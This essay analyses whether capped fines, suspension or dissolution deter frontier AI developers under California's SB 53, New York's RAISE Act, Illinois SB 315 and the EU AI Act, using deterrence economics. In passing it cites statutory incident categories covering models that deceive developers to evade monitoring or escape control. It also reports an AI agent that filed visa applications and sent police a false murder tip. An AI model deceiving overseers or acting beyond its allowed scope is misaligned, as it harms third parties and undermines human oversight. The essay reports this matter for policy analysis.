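# Whether capped fines, suspension or dissolution can make frontier AI developers obey safety law

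## The safety rules and penalties that frontier AI developers now face

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2024, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that require these companies to assess whether their models could contribute to a catastrophe and to document how they manage that risk. All four laws rely mainly on fines and set a maximum fine, or penalty cap. In the three state laws, the cap is between $1 million and $3 million per violation for companies with revenue above $500 million a year.

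A million-dollar fine can work as either a sanction or a price. A sanction is a penalty for doing what the law forbids, while a price is a charge that a company may choose to pay for doing something it wants to do. How the fine works depends on what the company gains by breaking the rule and on the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the probability that a court or regulator imposes it.

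A state that doubts its fines are enough can also suspend a company's business or dissolve the company. A fine leaves the business running, but a suspension temporarily bars the company from offering a product, growing or carrying on a licensed activity. While the order lasts, the company loses revenue and its customers lose the service. In a dissolution, a court or the state legally ends the company. The company cannot avoid this by paying, and dissolution harms innocent employees and customers as well as the owners.

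### What the laws require

California was the first state to act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on September 29, 2025, according to *California's SB 53* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on technology policy. The bill's text, listed in the AI policy database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to, and a large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

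Each large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework (a "frontier AI framework" in the statute) that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

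The framework must address ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer treats a capability as dangerous, the mitigations it then applies, and the risks of using its own models internally. The developer largely chooses what to commit to on each topic. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025), calls the approach "very light-touch" and notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A developer may also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

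A large frontier developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model, including summaries of its risk assessments, and must normally send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Examples include a loss of control that causes injury, or a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, materially raising catastrophic risk. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, although reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

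New York's law is close to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident and requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic. A new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator, administers the act and can write further reporting rules. Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement that names their owners and contact persons.

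Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is the first state to require an independent yearly audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied and describes any material deviations, and the developer then publishes a redacted copy. The audits and the framework duty both start in 2028. Qualified auditors may be scarce at first. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns developers that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and that safety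 researchers may lack audit experience.

The EU's AI Act is more demanding. *Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out its strictest rules for general-purpose models, which apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society that arises from a model's advanced capabilities. Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and secure the models against attack. The Act therefore makes mitigation a legal duty, whereas in the American states it is mostly a promise that developers write themselves. Providers can rely on an approved code of practice to show that they comply.

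### What a breach costs

| Law | Main duties | Penalty cap | Enforcer | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish transparency reports; report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | Attorney General | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement | Attorney General; Department of Financial Services for the daily penalty | January 1, 2027 |
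| Illinois SB 315 | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Same amounts as New York | Attorney General; state emergency management agency for the daily penalty | January 1, 2027 (disclosure statement); January 1, 2028 (framework and audit) |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Test models; assess and mitigate systemic risk; report serious incidents; keep models secure | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | August 2, 2025 (duties); August 2, 2026 (fines) |

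The three states' main penalty clauses are almost identical. A large frontier developer is liable if it fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a forbidden false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. In Illinois, it is also liable if it fails to have the audit done. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, up to the cap. Smaller frontier developers share some of the duties, including incident reporting, but these penalty clauses apply only to large developers.

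SB 53 does not penalize a developer for the harm its model causes. If a model gave expert help to someone who then killed 60 people with a biological weapon, the developer would owe no civil penalty under SB 53 as long as it had published a framework, followed it, told the truth about it and reported the attack on time. If its only violation was reporting late, it would owe at most $1 million. Victims might still have claims under other laws, which all three statutes leave in place.

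The ground for penalties that comes closest to a rule about safe conduct is a developer's failure to follow its own framework. How much this constrains the developer depends on the framework's wording. A developer risks a fine for skipping a test if its framework commits it to running that test before every release, but it has very little to breach if the framework says only that it will take test results into account. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep the framework vague, though New York's requirement of detail works against that.

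There is still a case for penalising these failures, because the state can act before anyone gets hurt and a missing document is much easier to prove in court than carelessness in training a model. But a cap that might seem sensible for late paperwork also applies to a developer that knowingly abandons a central safeguard.

The EU can fine developers on broader grounds. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the act's relevant rules, so inadequate mitigation can itself be grounds for a fine. It may also fine providers for withholding information, giving misleading information, or refusing access to a model for evaluation. These powers have applied since August 2, 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

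The €15 million figure sets the cap only for providers with turnover below €500 million, because 3% of any higher turnover is a larger sum. For a company with worldwide revenue of $20 billion, the EU cap is $600 million. California's attorney general would have to prove 600 violations, and win the maximum penalty for each, to reach the same total.

None of the three state laws provides for suspending or dissolving a developer. New York and Illinois come nearest, by barring a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Neither statute lets the regulator shut down a developer that ignores this rule, though it resembles a licensing requirement. The specific penalty for operating without a filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus any unpaid fees. SB 53 mentions injunctions only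 to protect whistleblowers. The EU's act does allow a form of suspension, since the Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, *Article 93*), but its penalties for these providers do not include dissolution. Any attempt to dissolve a frontier developer would have to rely on other law.

### How legislators arrived at the caps

The first American proposal, SB 1047, was far harsher. Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, introduced the California bill in 2024 to cover models that took 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a developer would have faced a penalty if its model caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training,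 and 30% for a repeat offence. That meant $10 million and then $30 million for a model with $100 million of computing costs, or $100 million and then $300 million for a model with $1 billion.

The bill would have tied fines to harm or imminent danger and increased them with the scale of the model. It would also have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk and allowed the attorney general to seek injunctions and punitive damages.

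Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security, and that it applied strict standards even to basic functions. He also wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable," which sounded tougher than the law he signed a year later.

An earlier version of SB 53 capped fines at $10 million. By September 2025 the cap was $1 million, and the committee lists the reduction among amendments that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns." The same round of amendments dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Two groups that represent technology companies, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill. The California Chamber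 of Commerce and two other trade associations opposed it unless it changed further, though the committee cautions that some groups may not have had time to respond to the latest amendments. Anthropic and a coalition of labor, civil society and AI safety groups supported the bill.

New York's fines fell by the same proportion. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul's amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million (Future of Privacy Forum, *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*). The New York Law Journal (2025) reported that she had pressed for much lower penalties in the negotiations. *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* (Andrews) attributes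 the changes to pressure from the technology industry, though the bill's sponsors wanted stronger guardrails. Illinois then adopted New York's reduced amounts.

One argument for New York's cut in penalties was that the same few companies operate in every state, and widely different penalties would have added to what critics call a compliance patchwork. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, notes that the new amounts bring the state closer to California. Consistency is a reason to match California, but it doesn't explain why the common figure should be $1 million rather than $10 million.

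In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued that many state AI bills, including proposals in California and New York, impose costs outside the state that far outweigh the local benefits. This objection applies more to the duties than to the fines, because a company that complies pays no fine, however high the cap. A high cap burdens an honest company mainly when the rules are too vague for it to know whether it has complied. The good-faith exemption for statements removes some of that concern, but no equivalent exemption protects a developer that misreads its own framework.

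When Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, he said the alternative to guardrails was to let "a handful of actors" evade accountability and push the costs onto ordinary people, Capitol News Illinois reported. But the bill he signed set the lower penalties, and these may spread further. Two members of Congress floated a draft in June 2026 that would make the three-state regime federal, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*.

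Lawyers disagree about how severe these penalties are. *AI at the Frontier* (2025), from the legal blog Data Privacy and Security Insider, called California's $1 million cap "a high ceiling" that was likely to encourage compliance. The New York Law Journal called the stakes "modest" in New York, where the cap for a repeat violation is $3 million. A company at the $500 million annual revenue threshold takes in $1 million in about 18 hours, and one with $20 billion in annual revenue does so in less than half an hour.

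## When a capped fine works like a price

Since Jeremy Bentham in the 18th century, economists have analyzed punishment by comparing an offender's gain with the penalty it can expect. Becker (1968) revived the subject in *Crime and punishment*, which treats the state as choosing the size and form of punishment and how much to spend on catching offenders. That spending helps determine the probability of punishment.

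### The deterrence formula

Suppose that a company gains g by breaking a rule and faces a probability p that a court will fine it f. Suppose also that the company cares only about money, that its managers act in its interest, and that it considers a 10% chance of losing $10 million just as bad as a certain loss of $1 million. It will then comply if g is less than the expected penalty, p × f, and break the rule if g is more.

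*Law, Public Enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell 2008), a survey of this literature, gives the standard formula for the right fine. If a violation does harm h and is punished with probability p, the fine should be h/p, so that the expected penalty equals h. For example, if a violation does $10 million of harm and courts punish one violation in five, the fine should be $50 million. A company that commits five such violations will pay once, on average, and that payment covers the harm from all five.

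If the law caps the penalty at $1 million, the expected penalty falls to $200,000. The company will then go ahead with any violation worth more than that to it, even though each one costs other people $10 million.

The state could try to close this gap by catching more violations, but p, the probability of catching one, can't rise above 1. If the gain from a violation is larger than the cap, the company profits even if it pays the maximum fine every time. A cap also prevents the state from raising fines beyond it, which would be cheaper than detecting more violations. Becker's argument, as Polinsky and Shavell explain it, was that investigators cost money while a fine only transfers it, so the state should raise fines as far as it can before it pays for more detection.

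Errors by courts weaken deterrence further. If a court acquits 30% of guilty companies and convicts 10% of innocent ones, breaking the rule adds only 60% of p × f to a company's expected fine. A vague safety framework makes both kinds of error more likely, because a judge has to guess what the developer promised.

The state AI laws penalize conduct rather than harm, which affects what counts as harm in the formula. Polinsky and Shavell compare fining a company for storing chemicals in a substandard tank with fining it when the tank bursts. The fine for using the tank can be much smaller, because it only has to match the expected harm, which is the harm from a spill multiplied by the chance of one.

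Suppose that skipping a test raises the chance of a $1 billion accident by 1 in 10,000. The expected harm is $100,000, and if courts punish half of such violations, the right fine is $200,000, well within California's $1 million cap. If skipping the test raises the chance by 1 in 100, the right fine is $20 million. With the same odds of punishment, the cap is high enough only for violations that add less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of such an accident.

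Enormous fines have drawbacks. Polinsky and Shavell note that people see very high penalties for minor acts as unfair, and that companies afraid of being wrongly found at fault may take excessive precautions. They also explain that a fine should rise with the seriousness of the act, so that a company that has already decided to pollute a river still has a reason to release less. The state AI laws scale their fines to severity, but a developer whose violation already warrants $1 million pays nothing extra for making it worse.

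### The caps measured in revenue

OpenAI told investors that its revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Anthropic took in $16.95 billion in the same quarter, as MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reported from the company's filing for its stock market listing. At those rates, each company takes in enough to cover the maximum fines under state law in less than an hour.

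| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | $16.95 billion |
| Time to take in $1 million | 13 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Time to take in $3 million | 40 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 3% of a year's revenue at this rate | $1.2 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Time to take in that 3% | 11 days | 11 days |

The EU's 3% cap equals eleven days of revenue for a company with steady revenue. It equals less for a fast-growing company, because the EU calculates the cap on turnover in the preceding financial year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). A full year at that pace would be $5.6 billion, and 3% of it would be $168 million, an amount Anthropic was taking in every 22 hours a year later.

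The deterrence formula compares a fine with the extra money that one violation brings in, not with the company's overall profit, so a company that loses billions can still gain a great deal from releasing a product early. The formula therefore applies to Anthropic and OpenAI even though neither has steady profits. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, after spending $5 billion on short-term computing capacity (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal as saying that OpenAI "remains far off from profitability."

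### What three weeks are worth

Suppose a developer with OpenAI's revenue has finished a model that will add 10% to its sales, or $1 billion a quarter. Half of that goes on the computing power to run the model and other costs, which leaves extra profit of $500 million a quarter, or about $38 million a week. The developer's safety framework commits it to a test that takes three weeks, but it is considering releasing the model without the test.

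How much a developer gains by skipping the test depends on what happens to its revenue during a delay. A delay mostly postpones revenue, since a customer who would have bought the new model in March buys it in April. If each model sells for six months before its successor replaces it, and a three-week delay pushes back the successor too, the developer still earns its $1 billion in extra profit, only three weeks later. At a 10% annual cost of capital, the delay costs the developer about $5.8 million.

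The delay costs far more if the developer never recovers the revenue. That could happen if the successor arrives on a fixed date, or if a rival releases a better model first and signs up the customers. The developer then loses three weeks of extra profit, about $115 million.

| Maximum fine for one violation | Chance of punishment needed if the delay costs $5.8 million | Chance needed if it costs $115 million |
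|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California) | None is high enough | None is high enough |
| $3 million (New York and Illinois, later violations) | None is high enough | None is high enough |
| $1.2 billion (EU, 3% of $40 billion) | 0.5% | 10% |

The figures for the new model are invented, but the result for the states doesn't depend much on them. Even if punishment were certain and the delay only postponed revenue, a $1 million fine would deter this developer from skipping a test only if the test took less than about four days. If the chance of punishment were one in two, the test would have to take under two days. California could deter the developer more effectively by proving several violations. Fines for six would outweigh the cost of postponed revenue, and fines for 116 would outweigh the cost of lost revenue. The EU's cap looks high enough in this example if the Commission is willing to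 fine near the maximum.

AI developers face commercial pressure to release models on schedule. The Information attributes OpenAI's third-quarter rebound partly to demand for its more recent models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), the company's annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months by the end of November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections. A company that has missed its targets has more reason than usual to want its next model out on time.

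Other duties cost much less to obey. Publishing a transparency report takes some staff time, and risking a $1 million fine to save that expense would be a poor trade. Reporting a serious incident is different because the news may lower the company's value. The Straits Times cites media reports that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. If news of an incident took 1% off the lower figure, investors would lose $15 billion. Securities law gives a company in that position reasons not to hide bad news, but California's fine for late reporting adds almost nothing to them.

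### Prices and sanctions

The h/p formula implies that a company should violate the rule and pay the fine if it gains more from the violation than everyone else loses, which many people find odd. The fine then works like a toll. The legal economist Robert Cooter argued in his 1984 article *Prices and Sanctions* that much of the law imposes sanctions rather than prices.

People respond differently to prices and sanctions. If a city raises its parking charges by 10%, some drivers park a little less. But if the penalty for breaking a rule is far larger than the cost of obeying it, nearly everyone obeys, and raising or lowering the penalty by 10% changes very little. Cooter concluded from this that officials should charge a price equal to the harm when they can measure it but don't know how people should best avoid it. When they know what conduct they want but can't measure the harm, they should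 require that conduct and set a sanction large enough that nobody profits by disobeying.

Sanctions suit the safety duties on frontier developers better than prices do. Nobody can estimate precisely how much expected harm a company causes by skipping a test of whether its model helps with biological weapons, so nobody can set the right price for skipping it. It is somewhat easier to decide that the company should run the test. California's law takes the form of a sanction because it forbids a developer to depart from its own framework. But if the fine is capped below the cost of compliance, a developer that cares only about money can treat the fine as a price, and that price bears no relation to the harm.

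Migotti (2024), in *Paying a Price, Facing a Fine, Counting the Cost*, argues that penalties are not prices, though some can easily be made to look like them. He rejects the view that both exist essentially to attach costs to actions and are therefore equivalent in practice. A developer that pays a license fee has done nothing wrong, but one that pays a fine has broken the law, and its customers, investors and regulators may treat it accordingly. Whether this difference restrains a company depends on how much people inside or outside it care that it broke the law.

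### The day-care experiment

The best-known evidence that a fine can turn into a price comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centers closed at four in the afternoon, but some parents came late and a teacher had to wait with their children. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six of the centers, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The other four carried on as before.

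Before the fine, the six centers averaged 8 late arrivals a week, and over the twelve weeks the fine applied, they averaged 16. The average didn't fall when the centers dropped the fine; over the last four weeks it was almost 19. In the four centers without a fine, the average gradually fell from 10 to about 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say that they cannot tell from their data which is right. The first is that the fine gave parents information. The contract didn't mention lateness, so a parent who came late too often could only guess at the consequences and might have worried that the center would expel the child. Once the center announced a fine, parents had reason to believe that this was the worst that could happen. The second is that the fine changed the norm, so that a parent who came late was now buying extra child care rather than taking advantage of a teacher's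 kindness.

A statutory cap gives a company the same kind of information that the day-care fine gave parents, but more definitely. A developer that reads SB 53 learns the most that California can fine it under that law for breaking a safety promise. Before the law passed, it might have feared something worse. The $1 million cap is also smaller in relative terms, at about 0.03% of OpenAI's monthly revenue, while the day-care fine was about 0.18% of an average Israeli monthly salary at the time.

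This result may not apply to companies, for several reasons. Gneezy and Rustichini point out that the offense was very mild and that parents knew the center would notice every late arrival, whereas a developer may hope to escape detection. They also expect that a large enough fine would have worked. And the parents had a personal relationship with the teachers, which a developer doesn't have with an attorney general.

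Evidence for the finding is mixed. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment with records for each family and again found that lateness rose, most of all among families that had often been late before. But online survey respondents say a fine would make them more punctual, although they may behave differently when they actually face one.

*Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019) helps explain why results differ. Subjects took payment for a task and could then leave the work to a partner. They faced either no fine for doing so, a low fine, or a fine in proportion to the extra work. Average performance was the same in all three groups, but selfish subjects did more of the work when there was a fine, as the deterrence formula predicts, while subjects who cared about others did less. When the fine went to the experimenter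 instead of the partner, so that it no longer looked like compensation, the subjects who cared about others became more compliant.

If companies behave at all like these subjects, the risk from a low fine depends on the developer. One that cares only about money won't behave worse because of the fine, but will ignore it when breaking the law gains it more. A developer whose staff feel a duty to keep their safety promises could behave worse, because a small fixed charge might make breaking those promises seem like an ordinary business decision. But AI fines go to the state rather than to the people at risk, which should make them look more like punishment and less like a purchase.

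### When the company cannot pay

Raising the statutory cap would help only until the fine equaled the company's wealth. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell analyzed people and companies that could cause more harm than they could pay for. A company with $100 million in assets loses the same $100 million whether it does $200 million of harm or $20 billion. It therefore takes too little care, runs too many risks, and has little reason to buy insurance for losses it would never have to cover.

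In 1981, the law professor John Coffee described a related problem, the "deterrence trap." As the chance of detection falls, the fine has to rise to keep the expected penalty the same. Once the necessary fine exceeds what the company owns, raising it no longer increases deterrence. Well before that point, heavy fines also harm employees and others, which makes courts reluctant to impose them.

The largest developers are far from this ceiling for most violations. At the lower valuation in press reports, $1.5 trillion, Anthropic would be worth 1.5 million times California's cap. If the state raised the cap a thousandfold, to $1 billion, the maximum fine would still be less than six days of Anthropic's revenue. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold would need two years of revenue to pay the same fine, which is an argument for setting caps as a share of revenue.

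The h/p fine for a catastrophe can exceed what a company is worth. If courts punish one violation in ten, a company worth $1.5 trillion can't pay the fine for any harm above $150 billion. An engineered disease that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm, valuing each life at $10 million, and no company could pay for that even if punishment were certain. The valuation also overstates what a court could collect, because it reflects hopes for future profits, which would shrink after a disaster. Anthropic has also already committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing, according to Rijo.

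Polinsky and Shavell note that this is a good reason to fine risky conduct before the harm occurs. Suppose that abandoning a safeguard adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of that $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, so if courts punish half of such violations, the right fine is $20 billion. Anthropic could in principle pay this, though it is 20,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

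Dissolution doesn't raise the limit on what shareholders can lose, which is the value of their shares whether a court fines the company or dissolves it. But dissolution can add incapacitation, meaning that the company no longer exists to repeat the act.

### What a developer risks beyond the cap

Everything so far has treated the fine as the only cost of breaking the law, and it isn't. Victims can sue, courts can issue injunctions under other laws, and customers can leave. A fuller version of the formula is that a company complies when

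g < (p × f) + (q × D) + R

where D is the damages that victims could win, q is the probability that the violation leads to harm and that they win them, and R is the expected cost of everything else, including lost business. The statutory cap limits only f.

Civil liability can be larger than the fine. In the earlier example, the developer gained $5.8 million by skipping a three-week test. Suppose that skipping it adds a 1 in 100 chance of a $1 billion accident, and that victims would recover their full losses half the time. The expected damages are $5 million. An even chance of a $1 million fine adds $500,000, for a total of $5.5 million. That is only $300,000 less than the gain, so even a modest fear of losing customers would make the developer run the test. If the added chance of an accident is only 1 in 1,000, the expected damages fall to $500,000, and the developer skips the test.

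The result therefore depends on how dangerous the developer believes the shortcut is. A developer that is too confident in its model will underestimate the risk of lawsuits as well as the risk of an accident. Victims may also struggle to win, because in an ordinary negligence case they must show that the developer was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm. This is difficult if a criminal used the model and might have found the same information elsewhere.

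Experiments on liability don't settle how well it deters. *Fines versus Damages* (Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach, 2020) kept the payment after an accident the same and varied only whether it was a fine or damages. Subjects spent less on preventing accidents when they faced a fine whose proceeds went to a good cause, which suggests that a dollar of damages might deter more than a dollar of fines. But in another experiment, summarized by the University of Alabama School of Law, subjects could be just as likely to commit a wrong whether or not they were liable for it.

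Unlike a fine, an injunction can stop a developer's revenue itself. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed requiring developers to register their models with the government. The rule would be enforced mainly by requiring other businesses to use only registered models, with fines based on annual turnover as a backup. A developer that refused to register would lose those customers, which would cost it far more than 3% of its turnover.

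Many companies also obey laws without calculating whether doing so is profitable. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the bill would formalize practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. If that is right, these companies would gain almost nothing by violating the law, and a $1 million fine is more than enough to deter them. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also says that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

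This is probably the best explanation of why developers comply most of the time, and it means that assuming a company cares only about money is too bleak. But legislators write penalties for the occasions when good intentions fail. Polinsky and Shavell accept that social norms can partly substitute for law enforcement, but add that private gains are often large enough to outweigh them. A developer may have run every test for years because the tests cost it little. The size of the fine matters when a rival is about to release a better model and the same test may cost the developer $115 million.

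### The debate over strict liability

SB 53 deliberately moved away from making developers pay for harm. Senator Wiener said that it shifted from liability toward transparency, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. By October 2026, interest was growing in a stronger form of liability, according to Kahn's *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* (2026). Under strict liability, a company must pay for the harm it causes even if it was neither careless nor ill-intentioned, as many places already require of people who keep tigers.

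The main attraction of strict liability for frontier AI is that victims wouldn't have to prove what a careful developer would have done, a question on which even experts disagree. Polinsky and Shavell point out that it also gives a company a reason to limit how much of a risky activity it carries on, because the company pays for all the accidents it causes. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no such reason. Under strict liability, a developer would have to consider whether to release a dangerous model at all, as well as how carefully to test it.

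Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. A developer that gives its model away can't supervise the people who use it or charge them enough to cover the risk. A developer that must pay for its customers' accidents may prefer to run the service itself, to control the risk and keep the profit.

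Strict liability would be a weak response to the incidents that Kahn reports alongside the debate. One of Anthropic's AI agents tried to fill in visa applications on a State Department website and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Nobody processed the applications because they were incomplete, and the police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic would have owed almost nothing in damages because the incidents did so little harm, even though they showed a failure of control that could have been serious in other circumstances.

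Strict liability would help most with harms that exceed the statutory caps but not the developer's wealth. One example is a $1 billion cyberattack, which a company with OpenAI's revenue could pay for. A pandemic would cause more damage than the developer could pay for, so the judgment-proof problem is as bad under strict liability as under negligence. Legislators could require developers to carry insurance, but insurers can run out of money too.

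## How violations are found and counted

Under a cap of $1 million per violation, the amount a developer pays also depends on whether anyone discovers the violation and how many violations a court counts.

The probability of punishment in the deterrence formula combines two separate events, because someone has to discover the violation and the state then has to prove it. Let d be the chance of discovery, w the chance that the state wins its case, n the number of violations that the court counts, and F the fine for each. The expected penalty is then

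d × w × n × F

SB 53 caps F but does not set the other terms. Suppose the state discovers one violation in five and wins half its cases. A $1 million fine has an expected cost of only $100,000. The developer in the earlier example gained $5.8 million by skipping a three-week test, so a court would have to count 58 violations to cancel that gain, compared with six if punishment were certain. For a developer that cares only about expected cost, doubling the number of violations counted has the same effect as doubling the chance of discovery, and it costs the state much less.

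### One missing assessment, counted four ways

Suppose that a developer releases a new or substantially modified model on the first day of every second month, starting on January 1. The law requires each transparency report to summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, and all six reports leave the summary out. By December 31, the maximum penalty could be any of these:

| How the court counts | Violations | Maximum penalty | Time for OpenAI to take in that sum |
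|---|---|---|---|
| Once, as a single course of conduct | 1 | $1 million | 13 minutes |
| Once per model | 6 | $6 million | 80 minutes |
| Once per day on which any summary is missing | 365 | $365 million | 3.4 days |
| Once per model per day | 1,283 | $1.28 billion | 12 days |

The last column uses OpenAI's revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The highest count would bring California's penalty slightly above the EU's maximum for a company of that size. The counting rule therefore affects the penalty far more than the legislature's decision to cut the cap from $10 million to $1 million.

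The text of SB 53 partly settles how to count violations. The penalty section, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), applies to a large frontier developer that "fails to publish or transmit a compliant document" and sets the maximum penalty "per violation". According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys each new or substantially modified model. Six incomplete reports are six noncompliant documents, so the most natural reading is to count one violation per model. By the same logic, each unreported incident and each missing quarterly summary of internal risks should count separately.

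Daily counting has much less support. SB 53's penalty section doesn't mention days. The neighboring *Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code § 22757.4* (2024), which enforces California's AI Transparency Act, sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation and treats each day as "a discrete violation". A court would probably infer that legislators who had written a daily rule in 2024 left it out of SB 53 deliberately. The AI Transparency Act deals with matters such as tools for detecting AI-generated images, yet a company that breaks it for a year owes about $1.8 million, while one that withholds a single risk assessment under SB 53 for a year probably owes at most $1 million.

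The text is least clear about how to count the violation that matters most, a developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. If a developer commits in its framework to run four tests on every model, then skips all four on two models, a court could count one violation, two, or eight. It could also offset a high count with a low fine for each violation, since the amount depends on severity. A judge who thinks $2 million is the right total can reach it by fining the developer $1 million twice or $250,000 eight times.

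### Who holds the evidence

Regulators need a developer's help to check a frontier model before release, whereas an inspector can test the water downstream of a factory without the factory's help. The developer holds the model, the test results and the internal messages about whether the tests were good enough. It also wrote the promises a court would judge it against.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues first that California's law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. That is a little too harsh, because the law makes developers produce documents that others can check. But a developer may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must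 explain its redactions and keep the full version for five years, which helps an investigator who already has a reason to ask for it.

Incident reports are supposed to supply some of those reasons, but the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. According to the Assembly committee, three of its four categories require actual harm: a catastrophic risk that materializes, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, or a death or injury that results from someone accessing, changing or stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Only the fourth, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, can occur before anyone is hurt. To prevent a catastrophe, a regulator most needs to hear about near misses. The bill previously covered more of them, and the committee lists this restriction among the late changes.

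The 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. A developer with poor monitoring discovers fewer incidents and so has fewer to report. The law penalizes late reports, but penalizes weak monitoring only if the developer committed to better monitoring in its framework.

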